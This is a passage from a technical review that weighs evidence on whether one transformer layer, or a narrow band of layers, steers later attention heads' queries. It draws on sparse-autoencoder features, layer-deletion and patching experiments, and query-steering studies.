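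The researchers also propose what they call the Subspace Channel Hypothesis: each later layer reads features only through its own small set of directions. They tested it on GPT-2 small. For each pair of an earlier layer $l$ and a later layer $k$, they took the decoder vectors $v$ of 1,000 features from layer $l$ and calculated how layer $k$'s output would respond to a slight increase in each. They then fitted a simple map from features to responses:

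$$r \approx B\,A\,v$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the feature's 768 dimensions to 64 numbers, and $B$ turns these into a response. On features held back from the fitting, the maps accounted for 57 per cent of the responses' squared length.

If the hypothesis is right, maps into the same later layer should use similar directions wherever the features come from. The researchers compared all 66 maps using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces would overlap by $64/768$, or about 0.08. Maps into the same layer overlapped by 0.57 on average, and maps into different layers by 0.15. Maps into layers close to each other also overlapped more than maps into layers far apart.

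However, Lee, Bang and colleagues measured the overlap between the maps' column spaces, which depend on $B$, which sets the directions of the response, and not on the directions that $A$ reads. Two maps into layer 9 both have to reproduce what layer 9 writes, so their column spaces would overlap even if every layer read the same directions. The result is good evidence that layers write in different directions, but little evidence about how they read. Comparing the row spaces, which depend on $A$, would be a better test of that.

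The hypothesis is still fairly plausible, given the narrow signals between heads in the circuit for names. If it is true, a feature can have little effect on the next layer but steer heads several layers later, so a survey of next-layer effects would miss some steering. Even then, steering might not be spread evenly, because separate channels can carry very different amounts of information.

### How long a feature stays active

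Whether a feature can steer distant layers also depends on how many layers it persists through. This is hard to measure with ordinary SAEs, because each layer has its own dictionary. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the stream vectors from every layer. They mainly used Pythia, a family of small research models, but also GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

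On a given token, most features were active at only one layer. The researchers had expected a feature to stay active once it switched on, since the residual stream preserves what earlier layers add. Over many tokens, the same feature was usually active at several layers. For example, it might appear at layer 8 on one token and at layer 14 on another.

To measure this, the researchers calculated how the activity of feature $j$ at token $t$ is distributed over the layers:

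$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

Here $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the feature's activity at layer $\ell$. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. If a feature is active only at layer 5 on half of its tokens and only at layer 15 on the other half, its variance is zero on each token but 25 over all of them together. If it were equally active at layers 5 and 15 on every token, the variance would be 25 both on each token and over all of them.

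Real features are much closer to the first pattern. A feature's variance on a single token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of its variance over all its tokens. The variance over all its tokens was 54 to 88 per cent of the variance over all features together, and this share tended to be higher in larger models. Most features therefore had no fixed layer.

This is a problem for the writing version of the single-layer claim. If the feature for "the question asks for a fruit" appears at layer 12 in one text and layer 20 in another, no single layer writes it every time. But the study didn't look at attention, so it doesn't show whether features that steer queries behave like the rest.

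Features also may not disappear as quickly as these results suggest. The SAE allows only 32 features to be active in each stream vector, so a feature could remain in the stream but drop out of the top 32 because later layers have added stronger ones. Lawson and colleagues found that stream vectors grow longer with depth in the Pythia models, so a contribution of fixed size makes up a shrinking share of the vector. Later layers might also represent the same property in a different direction. The researchers tried to allow for this by translating every layer's vectors into a form closer to the final layer's. Features then stayed active somewhat longer on a single token, but the overall pattern was similar. The results are less secure for the two newer models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, where the SAE left 21 and 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with about 10 per cent in the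 Pythia models.

Experiments on particular tasks suggest that steering information can persist across layers. In the task with invented labels, for example, the heads that read this information are spread over many layers. Unless later layers keep rewriting the information, it must stay in the residual stream long enough for all of these heads to use it.

### Presence and concentration

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with the single-layer view, because steering can occur at every depth and still be concentrated in one layer. In a 40-layer model, for example, one layer could do 51 per cent of all query steering while each of the others did about 1.3 per cent. Every layer would still contain features that steer queries. Removing one of those features would move attention at any depth, usually more than removing a control would.

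The counts of specialists couldn't reveal such a concentration even if it existed, because no layer in the three models could hold a majority of the specialists, even with every feature qualifying. In Gemma-2-9B, where an average of 53.8 per cent of a layer's features are specialists, such a layer would hold less than 5 per cent of the model's total. The ceiling is about 10 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and about a third in Llama-3.1-8B.

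Features that could steer a head strongly are common in every layer of the Gemma models, so the weights show nothing like the spike that the strongest form of the single-layer claim predicts. A defender who gives this reply therefore has to argue that most of this capacity goes unused outside the special layer. The interventions limit that argument too, since specialists from every layer tested moved attention on at least some text.

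Defenders of the distributed view have a similar problem, because they need to show that steering on ordinary text is spread across many layers, and tests at peak activation can't show that. A fairer comparison would run a model on a large sample of ordinary text, remove each layer's contribution from later queries only, and add up how far attention moves. None of the studies discussed here has done this for every layer of a model.

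## Whether the middle-layer peak belongs to the model or to the measure

Without a measurement of that kind, the main reason to expect steering to be concentrated in the middle is the peak in Liu and Deng's layer totals. The peak could show that middle layers steer attention more strongly than other layers. It could also come from how Liu and Deng average the scores, which heads they include, or which dictionaries they use.

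### An average that softmax ignores

The totals are built from average raw scores, and softmax ignores any amount that all the scores share, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves. An average can therefore be high when attention is completely even, as these scores for three words show:

| Scores | Average | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
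| −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| −6, −5, −4 | −5 | 9%, 24%, 67% |

So three layers with averages of 0, 5 and −5 could produce identical attention, even though a plot of the averages by depth would show a sharp peak.

The problem affects Liu and Deng's whole profile. If the dictionary has $N$ features, the total for one head is

$$T = \sum_i \frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_{ij} = \frac{N\;\bar q\cdot\bar k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

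where $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the averages of all the features' pushes on the query and on the key. The total depends only on these two averages, so it contains no information about how features differ from one another. If one feature pushes the query towards a key and another pushes it equally far away, they cancel in $\bar q$, even though both steer the head.

Subtracting $\bar k$ from every feature's key changes all the scores for a given query feature by the same amount, so every simulated attention weight stays the same. (*WildCat* (2026), which presents a faster way to compute attention, recentres keys like this for the same reason.) But it also makes the average key zero, so $T$ is zero for every head in every layer. Since the middle peak disappears while simulated attention is unchanged, the peak consists entirely of something that doesn't affect simulated attention.

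Liu and Deng use this property of softmax to explain away Llama's negative totals. But a shared amount can change an average's absolute size as easily as its sign, so the same argument casts doubt on the peaks in both Llama and Gemma.

Training can give a transformer's keys a large shared component, which has no effect on softmax attention. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) compares the length of the average key with the average length of individual keys in an image-processing transformer. The ratio was about 0.5 after training and 0.07 with random weights. The researchers noticed this because they were replacing softmax attention with a mechanism that the shared component does affect, and training was unstable until they centred the keys. The result may not hold for language models.

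The totals don't seem to be a reliable indication of strength, even a rough one. Gemma's totals are negative in the early layers and strongly positive in the middle, so they probably pass close to zero somewhere in between. If they indicated strength, features there would barely steer attention, but Liu and Deng found query specialists at every depth. The argument for using the totals this way is that doubling the length of all a layer's queries would double both the shared part of the scores and the differences between scores.

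A better profile would measure how far scores spread around their average. For query feature $i$, with average score $\bar s_i$, this is the variance

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \left(s_{ij}-\bar s_i\right)^2$$

The variance is zero for the scores 5, 5, 5 and two thirds for each of the other sets in the table. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, studies attention scores in this centred form, with each row's average subtracted, in several families of language models. No one seems to have published layer-by-layer measurements of the variance for SAE features.

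Liu and Deng's counts of query specialists also avoid the problem, because they are calculated after the softmax. Liu and Deng describe a two-layer oscillation in Gemma's counts across depth but mention no peak in the middle. Their comparison of features with and without a link to output tokens is less reliable, because it sums each feature's ten highest raw scores. An offset of 5 adds 50 to such a sum in every head without changing any attention weights.

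### When the shared amount does matter

On real text, the shared amount need not cancel completely, because the running model multiplies each score between two features by how active both of them are. Suppose query feature $i$ has an average score of $c_i$ with all keys, and $r_{ij}$ is the amount by which its score with key feature $j$ differs from that average. At position $t$, the feature adds the following to the score of position $u$:

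$$z_i(t)\Big(c_i \sum_j z_j(u) \;+\; \sum_j z_j(u)\, r_{ij}\Big)$$

The first sum is the total feature activation at position $u$. If this total is the same at every position, the offset cancels. If it is 50 at one word and 30 at another, and $z_i(t)\,c_i$ is 0.1, the offset adds 5 to one score and 3 to the other. That difference of 2 would shift an even split of attention between the two words to 88/12.

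The normalisation step before attention removes some of these differences by rescaling every stream vector to roughly the same length. But vectors of equal length can still have different totals. For example, four features at right angles, each with a decoder vector of length 1 and an activity of 1, form a vector of length 2 with a total of 4. A single such feature with an activity of 2 forms a vector of the same length with a total of 2.

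A large offset could therefore make a head attend to positions where many features are active. This would be a real but crude effect, since it wouldn't help the head find a fruit or a name. To find out how much of the peak affects attention in this way, someone would have to record how total activation varies between positions at each layer. Without that record, the offset may have created a false peak or hidden a real one at a layer where the scores differ a lot but have a low average.

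### Where a feature was written

Even a perfect measure of how features steer the next layer wouldn't show which layer wrote them, because each SAE decomposes the whole stream at that point, including what earlier layers wrote. Suppose each of the first 20 layers in a 40-layer model writes 100 steering features, and each of the last 20 cancels 100. The number of steering features in the stream would then peak after layer 20, even though that layer wrote no more of them than layer 1 did. If the SAE dictionaries have a fixed size, the share of their entries that represent steering features can still peak in this way.

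A flat profile can also hide a specialised layer. If layer 10 writes 2,000 steering features and they all stay in the residual stream until layer 30, the profile will be flat over those layers and won't show that layer 10 wrote them all.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tried to trace features to their sources, using SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the public collections that Liu and Deng also used. For each feature in the stream after a layer, they looked for the most similar decoder vector in three other dictionaries: one for the stream before the layer, one for the attention block's output and one for the MLP's output. They then ran the model on ordinary text and code to see which of the three matches were active when the feature was. If only the match in the earlier stream was active,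 the layer had probably just passed the feature on. If only the match in the MLP's output was active, the MLP had probably written the feature at that layer.

In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, the sources of features were most uncertain in layers 0 to 5 and fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. The share of features that came only from the earlier stream rose from layer 16, and the share that came only from the MLP fell after layer 18. The pattern in Llama was similar. A profile of the later layers may therefore consist largely of features that earlier layers wrote.

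These results are rough, however. The largest group of features in Gemma had no active match, which Laptev and colleagues attribute to sporadic activity or matching errors. Features in Gemma also rarely seemed to come from attention blocks, whereas in Llama such sources were common. This is probably because the researchers' own SAEs for Gemma's attention outputs weren't good enough. The weakness matters because attention heads write the steering information in the best-understood circuits.

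Some features come from more than one layer. Laptev and colleagues traced a particle-physics feature in layer 24 back through Gemma. At layer 7, its predecessor had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a feature in the MLP's output, but only 0.30 with its best match in the earlier stream. Over the next several layers, the feature closely matched one in the earlier stream. At layer 17, the MLP was again the closer match, at 0.79 compared with 0.48. The feature seems to get its direction from at least two layers, 7 and 17.

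Transcoders could identify writing layers more directly. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain, a transcoder is a wide network with few active features that learns to imitate an MLP. Its decoder vectors therefore describe what that MLP writes. The direct contribution of feature $i$ in one transcoder to feature $j$ in any later one is

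$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

where $e_j$ is the later feature's encoder vector. The part in brackets comes from the weights alone. Multiplying $d_i$ by a later head's query matrix instead would show how a feature from a known writing layer steers that head.

A transcoder covers only the MLP, so attention blocks would need SAEs trained on their outputs. Kamath and colleagues tried combining the two, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the attributions, so they went back to SAEs on the residual stream. Patching avoids dictionaries. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the writing heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for names. It would also work on whole layers, but it shows only which layers write the information for one task.

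### Heads beyond the next layer

Liu and Deng's totals cover only the heads of the next layer, while the single-layer claim concerns all later heads. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, which form 861 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. The profile includes only the 41 adjacent pairs, less than 5 per cent of the total.

This limit matters less for the reading version of the claim than for the writing version. Suppose layer 12 writes a feature that a head in layer 20 uses. If the feature is still in the stream after layer 19, the SAE at that point can represent it, and the calculation for layer 20 will include it. A survey of adjacent layers could therefore find most of the reading, provided that each SAE's dictionary includes the features that remain from earlier layers. But it would attribute this feature to layer 19. In the calculation for the SAE after layer 12, the same feature might seem to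 do nothing, because the heads in layer 13 don't use it.

The limit could create a false peak if features in early layers mostly act several layers later while features in middle layers act immediately. It could also hide a real peak if the features in one layer mainly affected distant heads. Liu and Deng suggest that Llama may rely on such long-range effects more than Gemma does, which could help explain Llama's lower counts of specialists.

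The formula itself doesn't require adjacent layers. For a head in any later layer $r$, one can calculate

$$q_i^{(r)} = \mathrm{Norm}_r(d_i)\,W_Q^{(r)}$$

and compare the result with keys from the dictionary just before that layer. For Gemma-2-9B, this would take 21 times as many layer comparisons. It would give a table of writing and reading layers in place of a single curve, though it would still need some way to separate newly written features from inherited ones.

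### Comparing levels between layers

Liu and Deng also checked whether normalising each decoder vector separately, rather than as part of the whole stream, affected their results. They compared their scores with scores calculated without normalisation for 128 heads in eight layers of Gemma-2-9B. Within each head, they ranked the features by summed score in each version. The average rank correlation in a layer was 0.90 to 0.99 for features acting on queries and 0.88 to 0.98 for features acting on keys. They argue that this is enough because all their claims rely on the order of features.

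Normalisation can change the depth profile even when it preserves the rankings within each layer, because the profile compares levels between layers. If it multiplied every score in layer 20 by ten and left layer 10 alone, the rank correlations would still be perfect in both layers, but the profile would have a new peak. The sums that Liu and Deng rank are also taken over all keys, so for queries they consist of the same shared amount that softmax ignores.

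A better reply is their report that the findings on attention are qualitatively the same with and without normalisation, so the peak doesn't depend on normalising each vector separately. But neither version matches the running model, in which a feature's effect depends on how much of the stream vector it makes up. Suppose a typical feature supplies a tenth of the vector's length in one layer and a twentieth in a later one. Its actual effect on the query is then a tenth of the calculated effect in the first layer and a twentieth in the later one. The same applies to the key, so the actual scores are 1/100 and 1/400 of the calculated ones. If the calculated scores were equal in the two layers, the actual score would be three quarters lower in the later layer.

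Lawson and colleagues found that stream vectors grow longer with depth in the Pythia models, which makes this a realistic concern. If the same happens in Gemma and Llama without a matching growth in the features, the calculation overstates later layers relative to earlier ones. This could shift a real peak to a later layer or create a false one. Liu and Deng say measuring the effect would mean running the models on text, which their method is designed to avoid.

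### The distance between words

Both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 use rotary position encoding, but Liu and Deng's equations have no term for it. The encoding divides the query and the key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the word's position. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) explains that the score therefore depends both on how well the contents match and on the distance between the words. Written out for positions $t$ and $u$, it is

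$$s_{t,u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_c |q_c|\,|k_c|\cos\!\big(\phi_c + (t-u)\,\theta_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the angle between the query and the key in pair $c$ before rotation, and $\theta_c$ is how fast that pair rotates. If $t=u$, the rotation has no effect and the score is the ordinary dot product. So Liu and Deng's scores are what two features would get at zero distance, when a position attends to itself.

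The fastest pair rotates by one radian per token. If the query and key point the same way in that pair and add 2 to the score at zero distance, they subtract almost 2 at a distance of three tokens. The slowest pairs hardly rotate over many tokens, so leaving out the rotation does little harm for a head that relies on them, but the omission can badly misrepresent a head that relies on fast pairs.

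Leaving out the rotation would only blur the profile if heads at all depths used the same mixture of fast and slow pairs, but it could create or hide a peak if the mixture changes with depth. *SVD-Attention* (2026) makes a similar approximation when it analyses Llama-2-7B with a single matrix without positions, and notes that this is only a proxy for how queries and keys interact. Liu and Deng's interventions avoid the problem because the running model applies the rotation.

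### What the dictionaries contribute

Simulated attention makes all the features in a dictionary compete, whereas only a few hundred might be active on real text. Liu and Deng argue that this makes their test strict. The number of competing features can't have created the peak in the layer totals, because those totals come from scores before the softmax. It does affect the counts of specialists, but each model's dictionaries are the same size at every layer, so it probably distorts comparisons between models more than comparisons between layers.

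The SAEs' reconstruction error does affect the totals, but Liu and Deng leave it out because they argue that a well-trained SAE captures the main structure of the stream. Leaving it out would mostly blur the profile if the error were equally important at every depth, but it would make the middle look stronger than it is if SAEs missed more steering information in the early layers. Errors can also hide how information moves between words. When Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises the correct option in a multiple-choice question, error terms hid the contributions from other words, and the researchers couldn't trace the mechanism any further.

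Separately trained dictionaries could create a false peak even if the errors were negligible, because the totals give every entry equal weight. If a query scores 6 with names and 0 with numbers, a dictionary with one entry for each gives an average of 3. If the SAE at another layer splits names into four entries that each score 6 and keeps one entry for numbers, the average rises to 4.8, even though the head there treats names and numbers the same way.

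The SAEs vary with depth in at least one respect. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors averages about 0.8, but only around 0.55 in the early layers. This could come from a difference in the model itself. Liu and Deng's best evidence that the SAEs reflect the model is the two-layer oscillation in Gemma, but the oscillation appears in the counts of specialists, so it doesn't support the middle peak in the totals.

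No one appears to have recomputed Liu and Deng's layer totals with other dictionaries or on other models. The simplest check would be to train several SAEs of different sizes on each layer of the same model and see whether the peak stays in place. A more informative check would use a single dictionary for all layers, like the one Lawson and colleagues trained, and pair its features with the heads of every layer. Splitting would then affect all layers equally, so differences in the spread of scores would have to come from the heads and the normalisation before them. That would test the reading version of the claim fairly directly, but testing the writing version would still require transcoders or patching.

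## Whether one layer is necessary or sufficient

Researchers can also test the claim without a dictionary, by deleting or controlling a layer in a running model. In the fruit example, a layer that did all the routing would be necessary, so deleting it would leave the model unable to pick the fruit from the list. The model would fail in the same way on other tasks that require finding something in the context. To test whether the layer is also sufficient, researchers could replace "the fruit" with "the thing", so that the prompt no longer specifies what to look for, and then restore only this layer's original output at the end of the prompt. The layer would be sufficient if the later heads attended to the fruit again.

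A layer can be sufficient for routing attention without being necessary, and vice versa. If layers 15 and 20 each write "is a fruit" strongly enough to steer later heads, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. An early layer that represents which items are fruits may be necessary because the keys depend on it, even if it doesn't steer any queries.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Older studies usually found that language models still work well without any given layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), researchers deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (a perplexity of 15 is like choosing among 15 equally likely tokens).

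Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this more thoroughly on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have between 12 and 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, while the models read a million tokens of general text. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, except that interventions on the first layer and, in Pythia, the last were catastrophic.

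The swaps are relevant to query steering because they break links between neighbouring layers. If layer 20 writes a feature that heads in layer 21 use, those heads can't use it when layer 21 runs first. Liu and Deng's layer totals measure these links. In the middle of the network, swapping layers did even less harm than deleting them, so these models can't have relied heavily on such links for most words, although heads in later layers would still have received the feature.

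However, neither experiment rules out a routing layer, because the results of both were averages over ordinary text. If one layer handled all retrieval from the context, but only 5 per cent of tokens needed it, deleting that layer would spoil only about 5 per cent of the predictions, and the model would seem robust.

Results differ on tasks that depend on the context. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that deleting middle or deep layers from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B sharply reduced their accuracy on school mathematics problems. These problems require a model to keep using the numbers in the question and its own earlier steps, so the drop could reflect a loss of attention routing. But small errors also accumulate over a long answer. If a deletion left each token with a 99 per cent chance of being right, only 37 per cent of 100-token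 answers would contain no error. The harmful deletions also spanned a whole region of the network, and deleting a layer removes its MLP too, so the result doesn't point to one layer that routes attention.

Hybrid models come closest to having a single reading layer. They combine ordinary softmax attention with layers of linear attention, which uses less compute and compresses the context into a fixed-size summary. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) progressively pruned such models and traced retrieval to one softmax layer. This may reflect hybrid models more than transformers in general, since a model with fewer softmax layers has fewer places to do an exact lookup.

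They then tested what the linear-attention layers below contribute. They removed these layers' attention to test necessity and transplanted it from another run to test sufficiency, leaving the MLPs intact. Intervening on a single layer had little effect, except when they removed the first layer's attention. Intervening on blocks of consecutive layers had clear effects, and one block determined which entry the softmax layer retrieved. So even where one layer retrieves the entry, several layers seem to build its query.

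### Blocking one kind of link

Researchers can block attention from one group of tokens to another within a layer, rather than deleting the whole layer. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) did this with Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters and 28 layers. Laya generates no text, and its tokens can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. It reads a text, a question and several possible answers, each with a short name and a one-sentence description. A marker token precedes each answer, and the model computes that answer's score at the marker.

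The researchers paired each option's name with another option's description, so that the right answer's name and description no longer matched. On 320 such questions, their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name 66.9 per cent of the time. They then stopped every marker from attending to its own option's name in one layer, four adjacent layers or all layers (layers are numbered from zero).

| Layers in which markers could not attend to names | Questions on which the model followed the name |
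|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 16 only | about 26% |
| 12 to 15 | 56.6% |
| 14 to 17 | 16.2% |
| 16 to 19 | 15.0% |
| 18 to 21 | 51.6% |
| All 28 | 3.8% |

Blocking these links in layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41.2 points, about four fifths of the 50.7-point drop from blocking them in layers 14 to 17 together. But no single layer matched the four-layer drop, and blocking the links in layer 13, 17 or 20 alone also lowered the rate by at least five points. Khan and colleagues conclude that the markers read the name redundantly in several layers.

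The effect was specific to these links. With the names in their original places, accuracy was 90.0 per cent with the links blocked in layers 14 to 17 and 90.3 per cent with them intact. Preventing markers from attending to the question or the text in the same layers hardly changed how often the model followed the name. The same region also mattered in the four other versions of Laya that the researchers tested. They had wrongly predicted that markers would read names in the first third of the network.

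The experiment locates the reading layers, where information moves from the name to the marker. It doesn't show which layers wrote the features that made the markers attend to the name. Such features may not be needed, because a head could attend by default from a marker to the name that follows it. The questions were also synthetic, and a model that generates text may work differently.

### What a small effect can hide

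The same study shows how deletion can give the wrong impression. When Khan and colleagues replaced the output of all the heads in one layer with its average, the rate fell most at layer 12, by 12 points. Doing this at layer 16 lowered the rate by less than five points, even though blocking one kind of link there had lowered it by 41. Layer 16's markers read descriptions as well as names, and some of its heads favour the name while others work against it. Replacing the output of all the heads probably had little effect because it removed both influences, which largely cancel.

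One influence can also override another. A version of Laya that the researchers trained with randomised names followed the name on only 11.2 per cent of questions. When they prevented markers from attending to descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the rate rose to 55.9 per cent, so names still affected the model's answers, but descriptions normally had more influence.

In other cases, removing a component causes later components to change what they do and make up for part of its contribution, which researchers call self-repair. Attention heads that take over in this way are called backup heads. In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, for example, Wang and colleagues found heads that contribute little to the answer until the name mover heads are disabled, and that then copy the right name in their place. Suppose a layer adds 3 to the right answer's score, and later heads add an extra 2.5 when it is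 missing. Deleting the layer lowers the score by only 0.5, which understates its normal contribution.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied a Qwen model that had to find and count records in a long text. After researchers disabled small groups of heads, other heads in later layers attended more to the target records. This suggests that later heads may compensate for disabled ones, but the observation was qualitative, so it doesn't show how much of the lost performance they recovered.

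Some compensation needs no backup heads, because each layer rescales the stream vector before reading it. Suppose the vector has two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. After the vector is rescaled to length 1, the longer part has a length of 0.8. If the shorter part is deleted, the longer part has a length of 1 after rescaling, so every later layer receives it 25% more strongly.

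An unchanged output therefore doesn't show that a layer had no effect. Other layers may have had the same effect, later layers may have compensated, or the deletion may have removed opposing influences along with helpful ones. Repeating the deletion at later layers helps guard against compensation. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), a study of how models use facts stored in their weights, compared a single deletion at layer 32 with deletions repeated at every layer up to 36, in case the next layer restored what had been deleted. But this doesn't separate a layer's effect through queries from its other effects.

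### Freezing the later queries

To isolate the query path, researchers can hold later queries at their original values, as Gao and Gao did with two heads in Qwen. For a whole layer, this means deleting it once as usual and once with the later queries frozen, so that the later heads look for the same things as before. Any damage that remains in the second run must have passed through keys, values or MLPs. If $E$ is the loss from the deletion and $E_{\text{frozen}}$ is the loss with the queries frozen, the part that depends on changes in the queries is

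$$E_{\text{query}} = E - E_{\text{frozen}}$$

Gao and Gao also found that Qwen's final MLPs counteract the signal from the two heads, so its effect on the answer may understate its effect on attention.

The subtraction can still understate a layer's effect through queries if later heads compensate by changing their own queries. Suppose that deleting a layer does 2 units of damage through queries and 1 through values, and that this compensation recovers 1.5. The net damage is 1.5. Freezing the queries removes both the damage through queries and the compensation, which leaves 1 unit of damage. The difference is 0.5, a quarter of the layer's actual effect through queries.

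A stricter version removes only what the layer itself contributed to each later query. If $x$ is the saved stream vector just before a later head and $o_L$ is what layer $L$ added to it, the altered query is

$$q' = \mathrm{Norm}(x - o_L)\,W_Q$$

where the normalisation keeps its original scale. Comparing $q'$ with the saved keys shows how far attention would move if this layer's contribution were missing from the query and nothing else changed. No later head has a chance to compensate. Doing this for every layer on ordinary text would test the writing version of the claim quite directly, at least for steering that passes straight from the layer to the later heads.

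### Controlling the queries of one layer

Evidence on sufficiency comes from restoring or controlling part of a model's computation. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports a restoration experiment on a copy of Qwen3-4B that rounds its activations coarsely to save memory. The rounding made the model worse at retrieval. Restoring one head's accurate output didn't help, and neither did restoring it only in the input of one later head. Restoring the outputs of 30 heads together closed 71 per cent of the gap with the unrounded model.

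On a simpler task, continuing a repeated sequence, individual heads did matter. One of them, in layer 2, feeds the queries and keys of heads in layers 22 to 24. So an early layer can write information that heads about twenty layers later use to direct their attention. The experiment restored queries and keys together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, controlled the queries directly. They chose one layer a little before the halfway point in each of three models: layer 17 in Qwen3-4B, and layer 15 in both Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained an SAE on the queries of every head in that layer, then averaged the SAE's features over examples of each kind of answer to get a prototype $c_k$ for that kind.

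To steer the model, they let it produce an answer, encoded that layer's queries as features $z$, and calculated how close these were to the target prototype $c_T$ compared with the others:

$$P(T \mid z) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z-c_T\rVert^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2}}$$

They adjusted $z$ in small steps to raise this probability, converted the result back into queries, and let the model generate again.

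The researchers' main test was a puzzle in which the model must describe a route through a grid with walls. They first fine-tuned each model on the task, then tried to make it choose the shortest route, the longest, or the safest (the one passing the fewest cells next to walls). An answer counted only if the route was valid and met the target. The table compares their method with putting examples in the prompt and with adding a fixed vector to the residual stream.

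| Model | Method | Shortest | Safest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Examples in the prompt | 29.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| | Vector in the stream | 53.9% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| | Queries of layer 17 | 55.5% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | Examples in the prompt | 12.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| | Vector in the stream | 38.6% | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| | Queries of layer 15 | 38.9% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Examples in the prompt | 26.9% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
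| | Vector in the stream | 39.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| | Queries of layer 15 | 40.4% | 9.6% | 5.9% |

Editing one layer's queries changes what these models do. In one example, steering towards a long route reduced the share of attention on the goal cell from 0.31 to 0.12. But even in Qwen, about 85 per cent of attempts at the safest route failed. Poor planning probably caused some of these failures, so they don't show that the layer lacked control over attention. One layer's queries therefore seem to be enough to influence the route but not to determine it.

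A successful edit would not show that layer 17 normally does the routing. The edit replaces whatever earlier layers contributed to these queries, so it tests layer 17 as a reading layer but does not test any writing layers. A strong enough edit might also work at a layer that normally has little influence.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared layers 5, 17 and 25 in Qwen, and layers 5, 15 and 28 in Phi on a different task, steering the style of feedback on students' code. The middle of the three layers worked best in both models. This is some of the better evidence that middle layers matter more for queries, but testing three layers per model can't show whether the effect is concentrated in one layer or spread across many neighbouring layers.

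Other single-layer interventions don't settle whether one layer is necessary or sufficient. The entity features in Gemma 2 shift later attention mainly through keys rather than queries, and nobody has shown that style modulation heads act through queries.

### A model with a built-in router

One recent result does look like a single dominant routing layer. Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, trained a 12-layer model with 433 million parameters and an extra component, a small network in each layer called a router. It reads the average of the stream vectors over the whole text and decides how strongly to suppress four learned directions in each head's output. If $o$ is the head's output, $d_k$ one of the directions and $r_k$ the router's weight for it (between 0 and 1), the output becomes

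$$o' = o - \sum_{k=1}^{4} r_k\,(o\cdot d_k)\,d_k$$

Taylor switched off the routers one layer at a time by setting their weights to zero. Perplexity was 15.0 with all the routers on and rose by 42.6, to 57.6, with the layer 9 router off. The next largest rise was 15.3, at layer 8, and no other rise exceeded 6.2. Layer 9 accounts for 55 per cent of the net sum of these changes, more than the half that the strongest claim requires. On the logarithmic scale of the training loss, its share is 42 per cent.

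This is nevertheless weak evidence about ordinary transformers. The model was trained with its routers and learned to depend on them, and Taylor expects that a model without them would develop different circuits. The router also acts after a head has attended, so it changes the head's output but not where that head attends. It could alter the queries of later heads, but Taylor didn't measure this. Because the router makes one decision for the whole text, it can't make the same head look for a fruit from one position and a vehicle from another.

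Even within this model, layer 9 does little routing. Its weights vary less between kinds of text than those of any other layer. When Taylor set the routers in layers 7, 8 and 9 to a constant weight of 0.5, the loss rose by only 0.067, to a perplexity of about 16. The model therefore needs some suppression in these layers but hardly needs a router to adapt that suppression to the text. All the results come from a single training run.

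### How much of the claim survives

No experiment has shown that one layer of an ordinary generative transformer is either necessary or sufficient for query steering in general. Self-repair and cancellation can hide a layer's importance, so the strongest claim could still be true, but that possibility is not evidence for it.

The band claim has better support, at least for reading and on particular tasks. Four layers out of 28 is about as narrow as the claim requires. In Laya, blocking one kind of link in such a band removed most of a behaviour, while blocking it in bands on either side had much less effect. But the heads that find the fruit or match invented labels are spread over much more of their networks, and nobody has shown that the same narrow band serves many tasks. The evidence still supports the weakest claim, that middle layers probably do somewhat more query steering than the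 rest.
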